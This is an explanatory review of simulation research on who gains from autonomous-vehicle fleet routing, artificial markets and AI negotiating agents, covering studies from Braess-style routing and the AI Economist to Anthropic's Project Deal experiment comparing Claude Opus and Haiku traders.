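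The other test used the interstate highways of eastern Massachusetts, with travel demand estimated from real traffic data. Both groups again gained on average. However, trips between two of the 56 pairs of starting points and destinations became longer, by 0.8% when the fleet made up half the traffic and by 1.3% when it made up all of it. Both pairs had relatively heavy demand.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The human drivers in the 2019 model have no personal tastes and always end up on the quickest route, so a small fleet has nothing to exploit. Jamróz and colleagues also found that both groups gained when the human drivers in their model chose routes almost entirely by time. Whether a small selfish fleet harms other drivers therefore depends heavily on how well those drivers already choose their routes.

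### A reward that includes other people's delays

The fleets described so far have a central operator that calculates the best routes. Autonomous cars could also learn routes by trial and error, as in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), where neural networks estimate how good each route is. The fleet can then affect other drivers without anyone planning it, although the designers still choose the reward the cars learn from.

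Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested a reward that includes the delay each car causes. They simulated 1,035 vehicles on a map of Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 on a map of Provins, France. Human drivers learned for 300 simulated days, each choosing among four routes, and then some of them switched to autonomous cars. The autonomous cars trained for another 10,000 days and were then tested for 100 days without further learning. Each car learns separately and no operator coordinates them, so they are a fleet only in that they use the same learning method.

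The reward for car i is

r_i = −e_i − b m_i

where e_i is the car's own travel time, m_i is its marginal cost and b is the weight on that cost. To find m_i, Psarou and colleagues simulate a day with all the vehicles, remove car i and run the same day again. All the other vehicles keep their routes and departure times. The marginal cost is the sum of the differences in their travel times:

m_i = Σ_{j≠i} (e_j with car i − e_j without car i)

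Suppose a car can take a 300-second route that delays others by 200 seconds in total, or a 310-second route that delays them by 50. With b = 0, the car is selfish and learns to take the quicker route. With b = 0.1, the rewards are −320 and −315, so it learns to take the slower one. At b = 1, the car would weigh others' time equally with its own, which is also the aim of a marginal-cost toll. But no money changes hands here, so the delayed drivers receive no compensation.

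### Reading the Ingolstadt results

When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were autonomous, travel times changed as follows compared with the period before the switch. The figures for b = 0.2 are approximate because they come from rounded differences.

| Weight b | Human drivers' trips | Autonomous cars' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
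| 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

Selfish cars made human drivers worse off, although nobody had told them to and total travel time fell. The social reward with b = 0.1 removed about a third of that loss, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points for human drivers. This is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance.

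Psarou and colleagues also report that the autonomous cars were better off with the social reward, but this is much less certain. The cars' average gain rose by only 0.05 percentage points, while the standard deviation was about 0.7, and there were only three replications. These averages and standard deviations don't establish a real difference. There could still be one if it appeared every time in matched runs, and Psarou and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across replications and in both cities. A safer reading is that the social reward at this weight did the cars little or no harm on average.

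The size of the harm to human drivers is also uncertain, because Psarou and colleagues stopped the simulated human drivers from learning once the autonomous cars arrived. Each driver kept choosing routes with the same probabilities, however slow some routes became. Real drivers would abandon a route that had become much worse, so the simulation may overstate their losses. It could also understate them, since drivers who all switch to the same alternative can create a new traffic jam.

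The decline at higher weights is surprising. If the other vehicles' routes are fixed, total travel time is the sum of e_i, m_i and the time the others would need if car i were absent. Car i's route doesn't affect the last part, so a car with b = 1 that improved its reward would shorten total travel time by the same amount. Yet at b = 0.2 the total in Ingolstadt was already slightly worse than under selfish routing, and in Provins a weight of 1 made both the autonomous cars and the system worse off.

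One likely reason is that the cars had trouble learning from the reward. The marginal cost adds up small changes in hundreds of other vehicles' travel times, so it can vary a lot from day to day even if the car takes the same route. Increasing b gives more weight to that variation as well as to the real delay.

In theory, vehicles that aim to reduce total travel time can also fail because human drivers respond to them. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) derives conditions under which such vehicles lower the total cost of travel, raise it or leave it unchanged. The paper's "altruistic" vehicles minimize everyone's cost, so Jamróz and colleagues would call them social.

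### The same idea in a network without conflict

An earlier experiment supports the suspicion that learning is part of the problem. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, simulated 22 vehicles choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way at a junction to those on the slightly longer one. The researchers designed the network so that having everybody on the shorter route is best for each driver and for the whole group.

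After 200 days, ten of the drivers switched to autonomous cars. With a selfish reward and no random variation in traffic, the cars averaged 62–66 seconds per trip under three learning methods, and the human drivers averaged 64–70. When the reward included the delay to all other drivers, the averages fell to 58–59 seconds for the cars and 51–52 for the humans.

These selfish cars also made their own trips longer, so they were not exploiting anyone. Some kept taking the priority route, which forced other vehicles to wait at the junction. As with the pricing programs that overcharge by mistake, a program's failure to learn harms an outsider. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that standard methods often miss the best solution or take a long time to reach it, even in trivial cases.

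The toy network had no conflict of interest to resolve, so the social reward helped there by being a better training signal. The reward also differed from the one in the Ingolstadt study. Before adding up the delays, Psarou and colleagues used a function to limit each one to between −1 and 1, so delaying a driver by three seconds counted almost as much as delaying her by thirty. They then gave the sum a weight of 200. The weights in the two studies aren't on comparable scales, so the success of this one doesn't contradict the poor results at b = 0.2 in Ingolstadt.

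The same 2025 paper includes a small test on a map of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and collective interests do differ. Ten of the 111 vehicles were autonomous. With the social reward, six of the ten had shorter trips than with the selfish one, and the group's combined travel time fell by about seven seconds, or 0.4%, with most of the reduction coming from a single car. The total for all 111 vehicles fell by five seconds out of more than seven and a half hours, which is too little to show that the method works on real road networks.

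### Who would choose the social reward?

Computing marginal costs in Ingolstadt requires more than four million extra simulations, because about 414 cars trained for 10,000 days and each day must be rerun once for each car. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social reward only to the most influential cars. To find them, they generated 800,000 combinations of routes and calculated the average total travel time for each route a car could take. They counted a car as influential if this average differed greatly between its routes.

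All the results below are for b = 0.1. Positive numbers mean shorter trips than before the switch to autonomous cars.

| Cars with the social reward | Human drivers | Social cars | Selfish cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | – | +3.74% |
| Random 10% | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |
| Most influential 10% | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
| Most influential 40% | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| Most influential 50% | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% |
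| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | – |

Rewarding the most influential 40% of the cars kept about two thirds of the improvement for human drivers and needed about 40% fewer extra simulations, counting those used to rank the cars.

In the row for the most influential 10%, the cars given the social reward lost 0.18% while the selfish ones gained 4.21%. The two groups contain different cars, so the gap of more than four percentage points may overstate what an owner would give up by voluntarily adopting the social reward. The influential cars may have had less to gain from the start, for example because they travel at busy times or have poor alternatives.

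The other figures fit that explanation. If the influential 10% had also lost 0.18% under fully selfish routing, the other 90% would have gained about 4.18%, since the whole group averaged a 3.74% gain. This is almost the same as the 4.21% they gained after the influential cars switched to the social reward. The results don't include separate figures for the influential cars when they were selfish, so this is only a possibility, but it means we can't assume that switching to the social reward caused the four-point gap.

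The comparison is fairer for the 10% of cars that were randomly assigned the social reward. They gained 0.33 points less than the selfish cars. This difference is also smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.7, so an owner's true loss could be close to zero or noticeably larger.

Owners may not adopt the social reward voluntarily, because switching could make their own trips slightly longer while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. If every owner reasons this way, no one switches. A manufacturer that controls all the cars could switch them together, but it would gain at most 0.05 points on average, and the switch would mainly benefit human drivers who are not its customers. A city that wants the social reward would probably have to require it or pay for it.

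The Braess example has the same weakness. Each of the 200 fleet cars takes 38 minutes, but any one of them could leave the fleet and finish in about 36 by using both narrow streets. *Optimal routing for autonomous vehicles* warns that passengers may see routing for the benefit of the whole system as unfair, and proposes a way to give them more equitable paths.

### An operator that gains from unpredictable roads

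A company whose customers can leave may care more about its market share than about travel times. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows how this could make traffic worse. In its model, drivers can join or leave a fleet by flicking a switch in the car. A minute in a fleet car feels shorter than a minute at the wheel to people who like being driven, and longer to people who don't.

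In one example, two identical roads each take 1 + q units of time, where q is the proportion of all drivers on that road. A unit of time in a fleet car feels like 0.7 units of driving to 90% of drivers and 1.3 units to the reluctant 10%. If traffic splits evenly, both roads take 1.5. The enthusiasts join the fleet because the trip feels like 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 to them, but it would feel like 1.95 to a reluctant driver. Reserving the quicker road for reluctant drivers who join doesn't persuade them if it is the same road every day, because they can drive it themselves.

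The operator can win them over by choosing one of the roads at random every day and sending 90% of the cars down it. The busy road then takes 1.9 and the quiet one takes 1.1. The operator always puts the reluctant drivers on the quiet road and the enthusiasts on the busy one:

| | Actual time in the fleet | How long it feels | Expected time driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 1.9 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
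| Reluctant drivers | 1.1 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Someone who drives alone doesn't know which road will be busy, so her expected trip time is 1.5. Both groups prefer the fleet, and the operator has the whole market. The average trip takes 1.82, which is 21% longer than if the operator had split the cars evenly.

The operator can start without all the drivers by copying the routes people already choose, which is enough to attract the enthusiasts. Once it has 90% of the cars, it can send them all down one road, chosen at random. The remaining drivers' trips still take 1.5 on average, but each now takes either 1.05 or 1.95, and the operator can offer these drivers a permanent place on the quiet road. If nobody disliked fleet cars, copying existing routes would win the whole market, and the operator wouldn't need to randomize.

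Who is harmed depends on the baseline. Compared with the time before the fleet, nobody in the final state is worse off by their own valuation, since every trip used to feel like 1.5. Compared with a fleet that split its cars evenly, the enthusiasts lose 0.28 so that the operator can attract the others. An independent driver has the same average travel time as before, but it now varies. To be sure of arriving on time, she must allow 1.9 instead of 1.5, and on half of all days she arrives far too early.

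Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling see this as evidence that a free market in fleet routing could harm society. Their example shows that this is possible, but the attitudes in it are invented, and its single operator has no competitors and knows how each customer feels about its cars. The most important assumption is that independent drivers don't know in advance which road will be busy. If they did, a driver could take the quiet road alone in about 1.1, which is better than both of the fleet's offers. Even the enthusiasts would then have a reason to leave the fleet, so an operator that had to announce its routes every morning could not keep its customers this way.

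## In simulated exchange, does inequality come from the traders or the rules?

In a simulated market, a researcher can give every trader the same wealth, ability and preferences, so any inequality that appears must come from the rules of exchange, what the traders happen to learn, or luck. Traffic simulations rarely put all drivers in equal positions, because a road map favours some trips from the start. The traders discussed here follow simple rules or learn from experience inside the simulation, and none is a language model.

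### Random bids in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks at any time, and a trade takes place whenever a bid is at least as high as an ask. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran such auctions with programs that named random prices and had no memory, strategy or aim. In one version, a budget constraint kept buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers from asking for less than their cost. These constrained traders captured nearly 99% of the available surplus on average, about as much as human traders in the same markets.

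A small example shows how random bids can do so well. Two buyers value an item at $60 and $45, two sellers have costs of $40 and $55, and no price may exceed $100. The best outcome is a single trade between the $60 buyer and the $40 seller, with a surplus of $20. If the $60 buyer trades with the $55 seller instead, the other two can also trade, but each trade creates only $5. Suppose a buyer and a seller meet at random and name random prices, repeatedly, until no more trades are possible. When the best pair meets, they are 12 times as likely to trade as either of the other pairs that could trade. The best pair therefore makes the first trade in six out of seven cases, and the market captures about 93% of the surplus on average.

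Even in a highly efficient market, the pricing rule affects how buyers and sellers split the surplus. When the best pair trades, the bid averages $53.33 and the ask $46.67. If the rules set the price at the ask, the buyer gets two thirds of the surplus on average. If they set it at the bid, the seller gets two thirds, and the midpoint gives each side half. The traders are the same under all three rules, and they have no intelligence with which to take advantage of each other.

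The outcome also depends on the spread of traders' values and costs. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when traders bid at random, the average price is close to the competitive price only if supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Otherwise, random bidding can repeatedly favour one side.

### A fair coin that concentrates wealth

In the yard-sale model, all the traders are identical. Two of them meet and toss a fair coin for a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. The coin stands for small pricing mistakes, which are equally likely to favour either side. Chakraborti (2002) found in *Distributions of Money in Model Markets of Economy* that this kind of exchange eventually leaves one agent with practically all the money.

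Suppose that one agent has $100, the other has $900, and the stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth. After two tosses, the poorer agent has one of these amounts:

| Tosses | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | $120 | $144 |
| Win, lose | $120 | $96 |
| Lose, win | $80 | $96 |
| Lose, lose | $80 | $64 |

The four results average $100, so the bet is fair. But three of them are below $100, and a win and a loss, in either order, leave the agent with 96% of what it had. After 50 wins and 50 losses, it would have about $13. The average stays at $100 only because a few very lucky agents win a great deal. The richer agent risks the same number of dollars on each toss, but that is a much smaller share of its wealth.

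The agents can also start with the same amount. If both have $100, the first toss leaves one with $120 and the other with $80. The poorer agent can overtake the other by winning twice in a row, but whoever is behind faces the same downward drift. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq proved in 2015 that in a very large population the Gini coefficient keeps rising towards its maximum.

This result depends on the stake rule. In one model from Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's *Statistical Mechanics of Money* (2000), two agents pool their money and divide it at random. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, and agents keep changing places within it.

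Redistribution also prevents the concentration. Suppose the $100 agent has won once and lost once, leaving the two agents with $96 and $904. A 1% wealth tax collects $10 and returns $5 to each agent. The poorer agent then has $100.04, which more than makes up its loss. An agent that had fallen to $10 would gain nearly $5 from the same tax, which is why nobody's wealth shrinks towards zero. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian and colleagues (2017) also bias the coin towards the richer agent. They show that a tiny group will then still hold a fixed share of all wealth unless redistribution is strong enough relative to the bias.

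In the untilted model, the poorer agent will probably end up with less than if it had refused to play, but "exploitation" is the wrong word because the coin is fair and the richer agent has no advantage to abuse.

### A norm based on a meaningless tag

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2001) describes how chance can create lasting inequality through expectations. Two agents divide a pie of 100 parts, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the demands total no more than 100, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every agent carries a visible tag, such as blue or green, which has no effect on the payoffs. Agents remember what their recent opponents with each tag demanded. They usually make the demand that would have earned the most against those opponents, and occasionally pick one at random.

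Suppose a blue agent remembers ten greens, of whom eight demanded 30 and two demanded 50. A green agent remembers ten blues, of whom seven demanded 70 and three demanded 50. Their average payoffs against these opponents would be:

| Demand | Blue agent's payoff | Green agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 |
| 70 | 56 | 0 |

When a blue agent demands 70 and a green agent demands 30, each has more reason to expect the same split next time. This norm can begin when several greens happen to meet blues that make high demands. The norm is emergent, and if equal agents are due equal shares, it is also exploitative in the sense that the split is lopsided. Greens still get more than they would without agreement, and a green agent that demands 50 instead will usually get nothing.

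The same accidents can also break the norm. With a memory of ten opponents, a blue agent that has always met greens demanding 30 will switch to demanding 50 after three greens demand 50. Under an equal split, five blues must demand 70 before a green agent lowers its demand to 30. Because the equal split takes more accidents to break, it prevails in the very long run. But the number of accidents needed grows with memory. If agents remember 100 opponents, it takes 29 to make a blue agent switch, so an unfair norm may outlast any period that matters to the agents.

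### Learning to barter

Agents that learn by reinforcement may first have to discover that trade is possible. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) placed learning agents from DeepMind in a world where they could pick fruit, eat it or offer it for exchange. Apple farmers were good at gathering apples but got more reward from bananas, and the reverse was true of banana farmers. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience.

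The agents learned to trade, and their prices mostly responded to supply and demand as textbooks predict. To see how location affects earnings, Johanson and colleagues built a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them. They then varied the walls:

- **No walls:** One price emerged everywhere, one apple for one banana.
- **Thin walls:** Agents could trade across the borders but not cross them. Apples were cheaper on the apple-rich side and dearer on the banana-rich side.
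- **Thick walls:** No trade crossed the borders. An apple farmer in the apple-rich region had to give three apples for a banana, while one in the banana-rich region got three bananas for an apple.

Removing the thick walls raised the total reward, but farmers who produced the locally scarce fruit earned less because the walls no longer protected them from competition. It's hard to see, though, why they were entitled to that protection.

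With thin walls, agents in the neutral region earned the most, an average reward of 1,797 per episode, because only they could trade with both sides. When the researchers removed three quarters of the neutral region's trees, their reward fell to 973, slightly less than their neighbours earned. The advantage of location therefore roughly offset the loss of three quarters of the trees. The designers had created this unequal position by choosing where to put the walls.

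With so few trees, half of the neutral agents learned to act as merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. Merchants earned 22% more than the other apple farmers and 32% more than the other banana farmers. These agents had the same role, region and learning method, so the gap came from what each happened to discover. But there were only four agents of each type, and the ones that discovered trading may also have been better at other things.

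Luck affected whole groups too. The neutral banana farmers earned about 26% more on average than the neutral apple farmers, although the map treated apples and bananas alike. The two outer regions had settled on different prices, and Johanson and colleagues see no inherent reason for the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers added a marketplace that always bought and sold at a fixed price. When it stood in the centre of the map, the agents adopted its price in all seven versions, which ranged from three apples per banana to three bananas per apple. One type of farmer gained and the other had to accept the terms. When the marketplace was far outside the fruit-growing area, nearly all trades returned to one for one. A designer could shift the gains between the groups by offering an outside option, as long as agents could reach it easily.

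### A planner that learns to tax

A designer can also accept that traders are unequal and let a program learn how to compensate. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2022, trained a tax planner together with the agents who paid the tax. In their Gather-Trade-Build world, four or ten agents collect resources, trade them and build houses for income. Some have more skill and earn more from the same work. An agent's utility is

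u = (C^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the money it holds, L is its total labour and η is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less to a richer agent.

An episode lasts ten tax years. Each year the planner sets the rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares. The planner can't see anyone's skill. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the work, explains that the planner also can't set personal rates, so everyone faces the same schedule.

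To keep this joint learning stable, Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced a penalty for labour and then taxes. They also exposed the agents to highly random tax rates before the planner began optimising, so that the agents had already learned to respond to many tax schedules.

The benchmark was the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates optimal tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly people's income responds to tax. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same rates. In one of the larger worlds, with four agents, the planner beat the Saez tax by 8% on a measure of total welfare that gives more weight to low earners, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity.

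The 12% figure doesn't show who gained. The product of equality and productivity would rise by 12% if equality rose by 40% and productivity fell by 20%, or if equality stayed the same and productivity rose by 12%. Maximizing this product builds in one particular trade-off between the two.

The agents also learned strategies to reduce their tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first $100 of annual income and 10% above that. An agent that earns $100 in each of two years pays $100 in total. If it earns $200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays $60. In a world with four agents, the missing $40 reduces everyone's refund by $10, so the agent gains $30 and the other three lose $10 each, without any trade between them. The planner's gains over the Saez tax already allow for such behaviour.

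Johanson and colleagues point out that all the agents in this world shared one set of learned parameters, so none could learn a trick before the others. Inequality here came from differences such as skill rather than from some agents learning better than others, which could explain the merchants' extra income. The tax changed how much of that inequality remained.

The planner has not become a tool for real tax policy. A companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and advises against using its learned policies in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still credits the planner with finding schedules that the Saez formula misses, but adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on how the designer defines social welfare and on agents responding only in ways the model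 allows. Real taxpayers could, for example, emigrate or hide income.

### Which learners keep their wealth

When traders reinvest everything they have, small differences in how they learn can become large differences in wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) analyses a market in which one of several states occurs at random each round. Each state has one asset, which pays out only if that state occurs. The asset's price depends on how much the traders invest in it.

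Suppose there are two states with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Trader A divides her wealth in those proportions, while trader B puts 80% on the first state and 20% on the second. B gains on A whenever the first state occurs, which is usually seven rounds out of ten. But he loses more in the other three. Over ten such rounds, A's wealth relative to B's changes by a factor of

(0.7/0.8)^7 × (0.3/0.2)^3 ≈ 1.33

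If they start out equal, B will have only about 6% of their combined wealth after 100 typical rounds.

Easley and colleagues connect this to regret, which they measure in the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. A trader therefore keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's. If one trader's total regret grows like ln T over T rounds while a rival's stays constant, the first trader's regret per round approaches zero, but its wealth relative to the rival's still shrinks like 1/T.

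A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible probabilities and gives more weight to those that predict well. If the true probabilities are on a finite list, its expected regret stays below a constant, and it eventually drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing. If the list contains only close approximations, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and it loses to any no-regret learner.

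The losing Bayesian can look successful for a while. In one simulation, its best guess at a probability was 80% when the true value was 70%. It held at least half of the wealth about half the time in the first 10,000 rounds, but after a million rounds its rival had nearly everything. The setup favored the rival, whose own list of options included the correct probabilities.

Two Bayesian traders can remain unequal in wealth even when both find the truth. In another simulation, one trader considered three hypotheses and the other considered the same three plus a fourth, wrong one. Each started by weighting its hypotheses equally, so the first gave the truth a weight of 1/3 and the second gave it 1/4. Their wealth should settle near the same ratio, 4 to 3, leaving the second trader permanently poorer because it considered one unnecessary hypothesis.

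Here the traders end up unequal under identical rules without anyone manipulating anyone. The winning Bayesian ignores its rivals and invests according to its beliefs, unlike the seller who lured a mean-based buyer with free items. Designers can also improve the learner. Easley and colleagues propose a Bayesian rule that never fully rules out any possibility, and a hybrid that switches to a no-regret method if its list of possibilities proves wrong.

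The model also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on prices, and its results depend on wealth compounding. In an auction or shop where profits add up from round to round instead of compounding, a slow learner may keep earning a modest income.

### Airlines that trade favours

In *Currency Systems for Efficient and Equitable Exchange Among Selfish Agents*, Jonker, Dignum and Meyer (2008) compare rules for exchange among unequal traders. Their agents represent airlines that have to repair an airport's gate and runway plans when a flight is late. Suppose aircraft X needs its gate for ten more minutes. Waiting would take the next aircraft, Y, 10 units of effort, and any other solution would take 50. An honest Y charges 10, while a selfish Y charges just under 50 and takes nearly all of the 40 units saved. Jonker and colleagues call this exploitation, though X is still slightly better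 off than without Y's help.

If all airlines charge honestly, money records who owes help to whom, and a debt limit prevents any airline from taking much more help than it gives. Selfish pricing makes that record inaccurate and favours large airlines. With more flights to rearrange, they can often solve their own problems, so others can't charge them as much. They are also more likely to own both of the cheapest solutions to another airline's problem, and can then raise the price of both.

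The experiments used ten airlines, the largest ten times the size of the smallest, and ran for 5,000 rounds. Each airline's total effort, adjusted for the money it held, ranged from 3,575 to 28,744 units when nobody cooperated. Honest trading with a debt limit of 100 reduced the range to 1,134–11,352. When all airlines priced selfishly, every airline did worse than under honest trading. The worst-placed airline had given 299 more units of help than it had received, after counting its remaining money, compared with 19 under honest trading.

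The airlines could try to punish an airline that priced selfishly by charging it extra until it had repaid its profits. But an airline that demanded slightly less than the full penalty would win the deal and still make a profit. When every airline overcharged and undercut the penalties, only the largest was better off than under honest trading.

Jonker and colleagues propose changing the money. Airlines issue their own credits, and everyone who receives a credit signs it. A credit's value is the product of its signers' reputations. Suppose airline Z earns ten credits from X for 10 units of effort, then pays all ten to Y for help that takes Y only 5 units of effort. Y has a reputation of 0.5, so its signature halves the credits' value. Y can then buy only 5 units of help from X, so it gains nothing by overcharging. Undercutting a penalty is no longer profitable either, because credits with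 Y's signature are worth less to everyone else.

But Z, the victim, gave 10 units of help and received 5, while X gave 5 and received 10. The currency removes the reward for exploitation but doesn't compensate Z, and the gain goes to an airline that did nothing wrong.

Honest airlines did better than the others in every mix tested with the new currency. These tests used a debt limit of 300 instead of 100, so their results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. The system also needs accurate reputations, which depend on knowing how much effort each favour took. Jonker and colleagues leave open whether airlines could profit by manipulating reputations.

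### Traders, rules and chance

| Simulation | Main source of inequality | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Random traders | Pricing rule, spread of values and costs | A different pricing rule |
| Yard-sale model | Chance, compounded by the stake rule | Redistribution or another stake rule |
| Tagged bargainers | Chance, preserved by memory | Hiding the tags |
| Fruit growers | Location and luck in learning | Walls or a marketplace |
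| Taxed builders | Differences such as skill | The tax schedule |
| Asset traders | Accuracy and speed of learning | A better learning rule |
| Airlines | Size, combined with selfish pricing | A different currency |

The asset market best supports the view that inequality comes from the traders, because better learners win there even though the rules don't favour them. The airlines support this view only under ordinary money. When the currency changes, selfish pricing stops being profitable even though the airlines' sizes stay the same, which is strong evidence that rules matter in that model. The tax planner is weaker evidence that rules matter, because it reduces the effects of unequal skill but leaves the skill gap in place.

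Chance alone can make identical agents unequal in wealth in the yard-sale model, and it determines which tag a bargaining norm will favour. In both cases, the rules determine whether the effects of early luck fade or last. The final distribution of wealth is therefore poor evidence of how it arose. A yard-sale market and an asset market with one superior learner can both end with a single trader holding nearly everything, and only a record of the trades would show whether that trader was skilled or lucky.

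## Do more capable AI negotiators take a larger share?

With language models, researchers can separate skill from luck by swapping the model behind an agent, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the prices each model gets. In these experiments, a stronger model usually gets better prices than a weaker one from the same developer. The evidence is less consistent for models from different developers, and for agents that know more about the other side or need a deal less.

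### One market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a real market, because people had real belongings to sell. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent, which traded for them in a channel on the office messaging system. The agents took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the employees could not intervene.

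Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one's deals would be carried out until they had answered a survey. They then carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

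### What the stronger model earned

The p-values in this table give the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
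| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price effects come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the direction of the effects is fairly clear, but their size is uncertain. The median item sold for $12. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike sold for $38 when the seller's agent used Haiku and $65 when the seller's agent used Opus, with the same seller and buyer both times.

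When a surplus is small, a few dollars can greatly change how it is split. If a seller would accept $8 for an item and the buyer would pay $16, a price of $12 divides the gain equally. Adding $2.68 to the price gives the seller 84% of it. But the total over a whole market is still modest. In the market that counted, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, and at that rate the two price effects add up to about $14 per person.

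If the gap counts as exploitation, it is because the split was lopsided. Haiku users did worse than they would have with Opus, but they could still gain from every deal. The gap was also emergent, since nobody had told the Opus agents to look for weaker opponents.

The number of deals is the most reliable result because Anthropic assigned the models at random. The agents chose their own trading partners, however, and Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. The raw average prices are even less reliable because Haiku and Opus buyers may have bought different things. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers.

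The participants were volunteers from a single company trading with colleagues, and at least one told his agent that he didn't want to be thought of as a haggler. Strangers might bargain harder. The entire gap comes from trades that never took place, because the only market whose trades people carried out had no Haiku agents. This matters little for the agents' behaviour, since they had the same instructions in every market, but it means nobody lost money by having the weaker model.

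### Whether people noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, these averages could hide an advantage, because selling for more and buying for less would move the ratings in opposite directions and cancel out. Satisfaction is a better measure. Opus users rated their satisfaction 0.22 points higher on a 7-point scale than Haiku users did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

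Participants also ranked the four sets of trades their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. The difference isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.345), but at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for it to be significant. Even if two thirds of all users preferred their Opus result, a survey of this size would fail to show a significant difference more often than not.

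Anthropic infers that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit a modest preference for Opus that the survey was too small to detect. Ordinary customers would be even less likely to notice, because the participants could compare all four results, whereas someone who gets $38 for a bike doesn't usually find out that another agent would have got $65.

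### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

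The estimates are too imprecise to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. An instruction to bargain hard could therefore have saved as much as the $2.45 that Opus saved. People also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

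### Nine models haggling over a price

A year earlier, in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had paired nine models as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer, and the two could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

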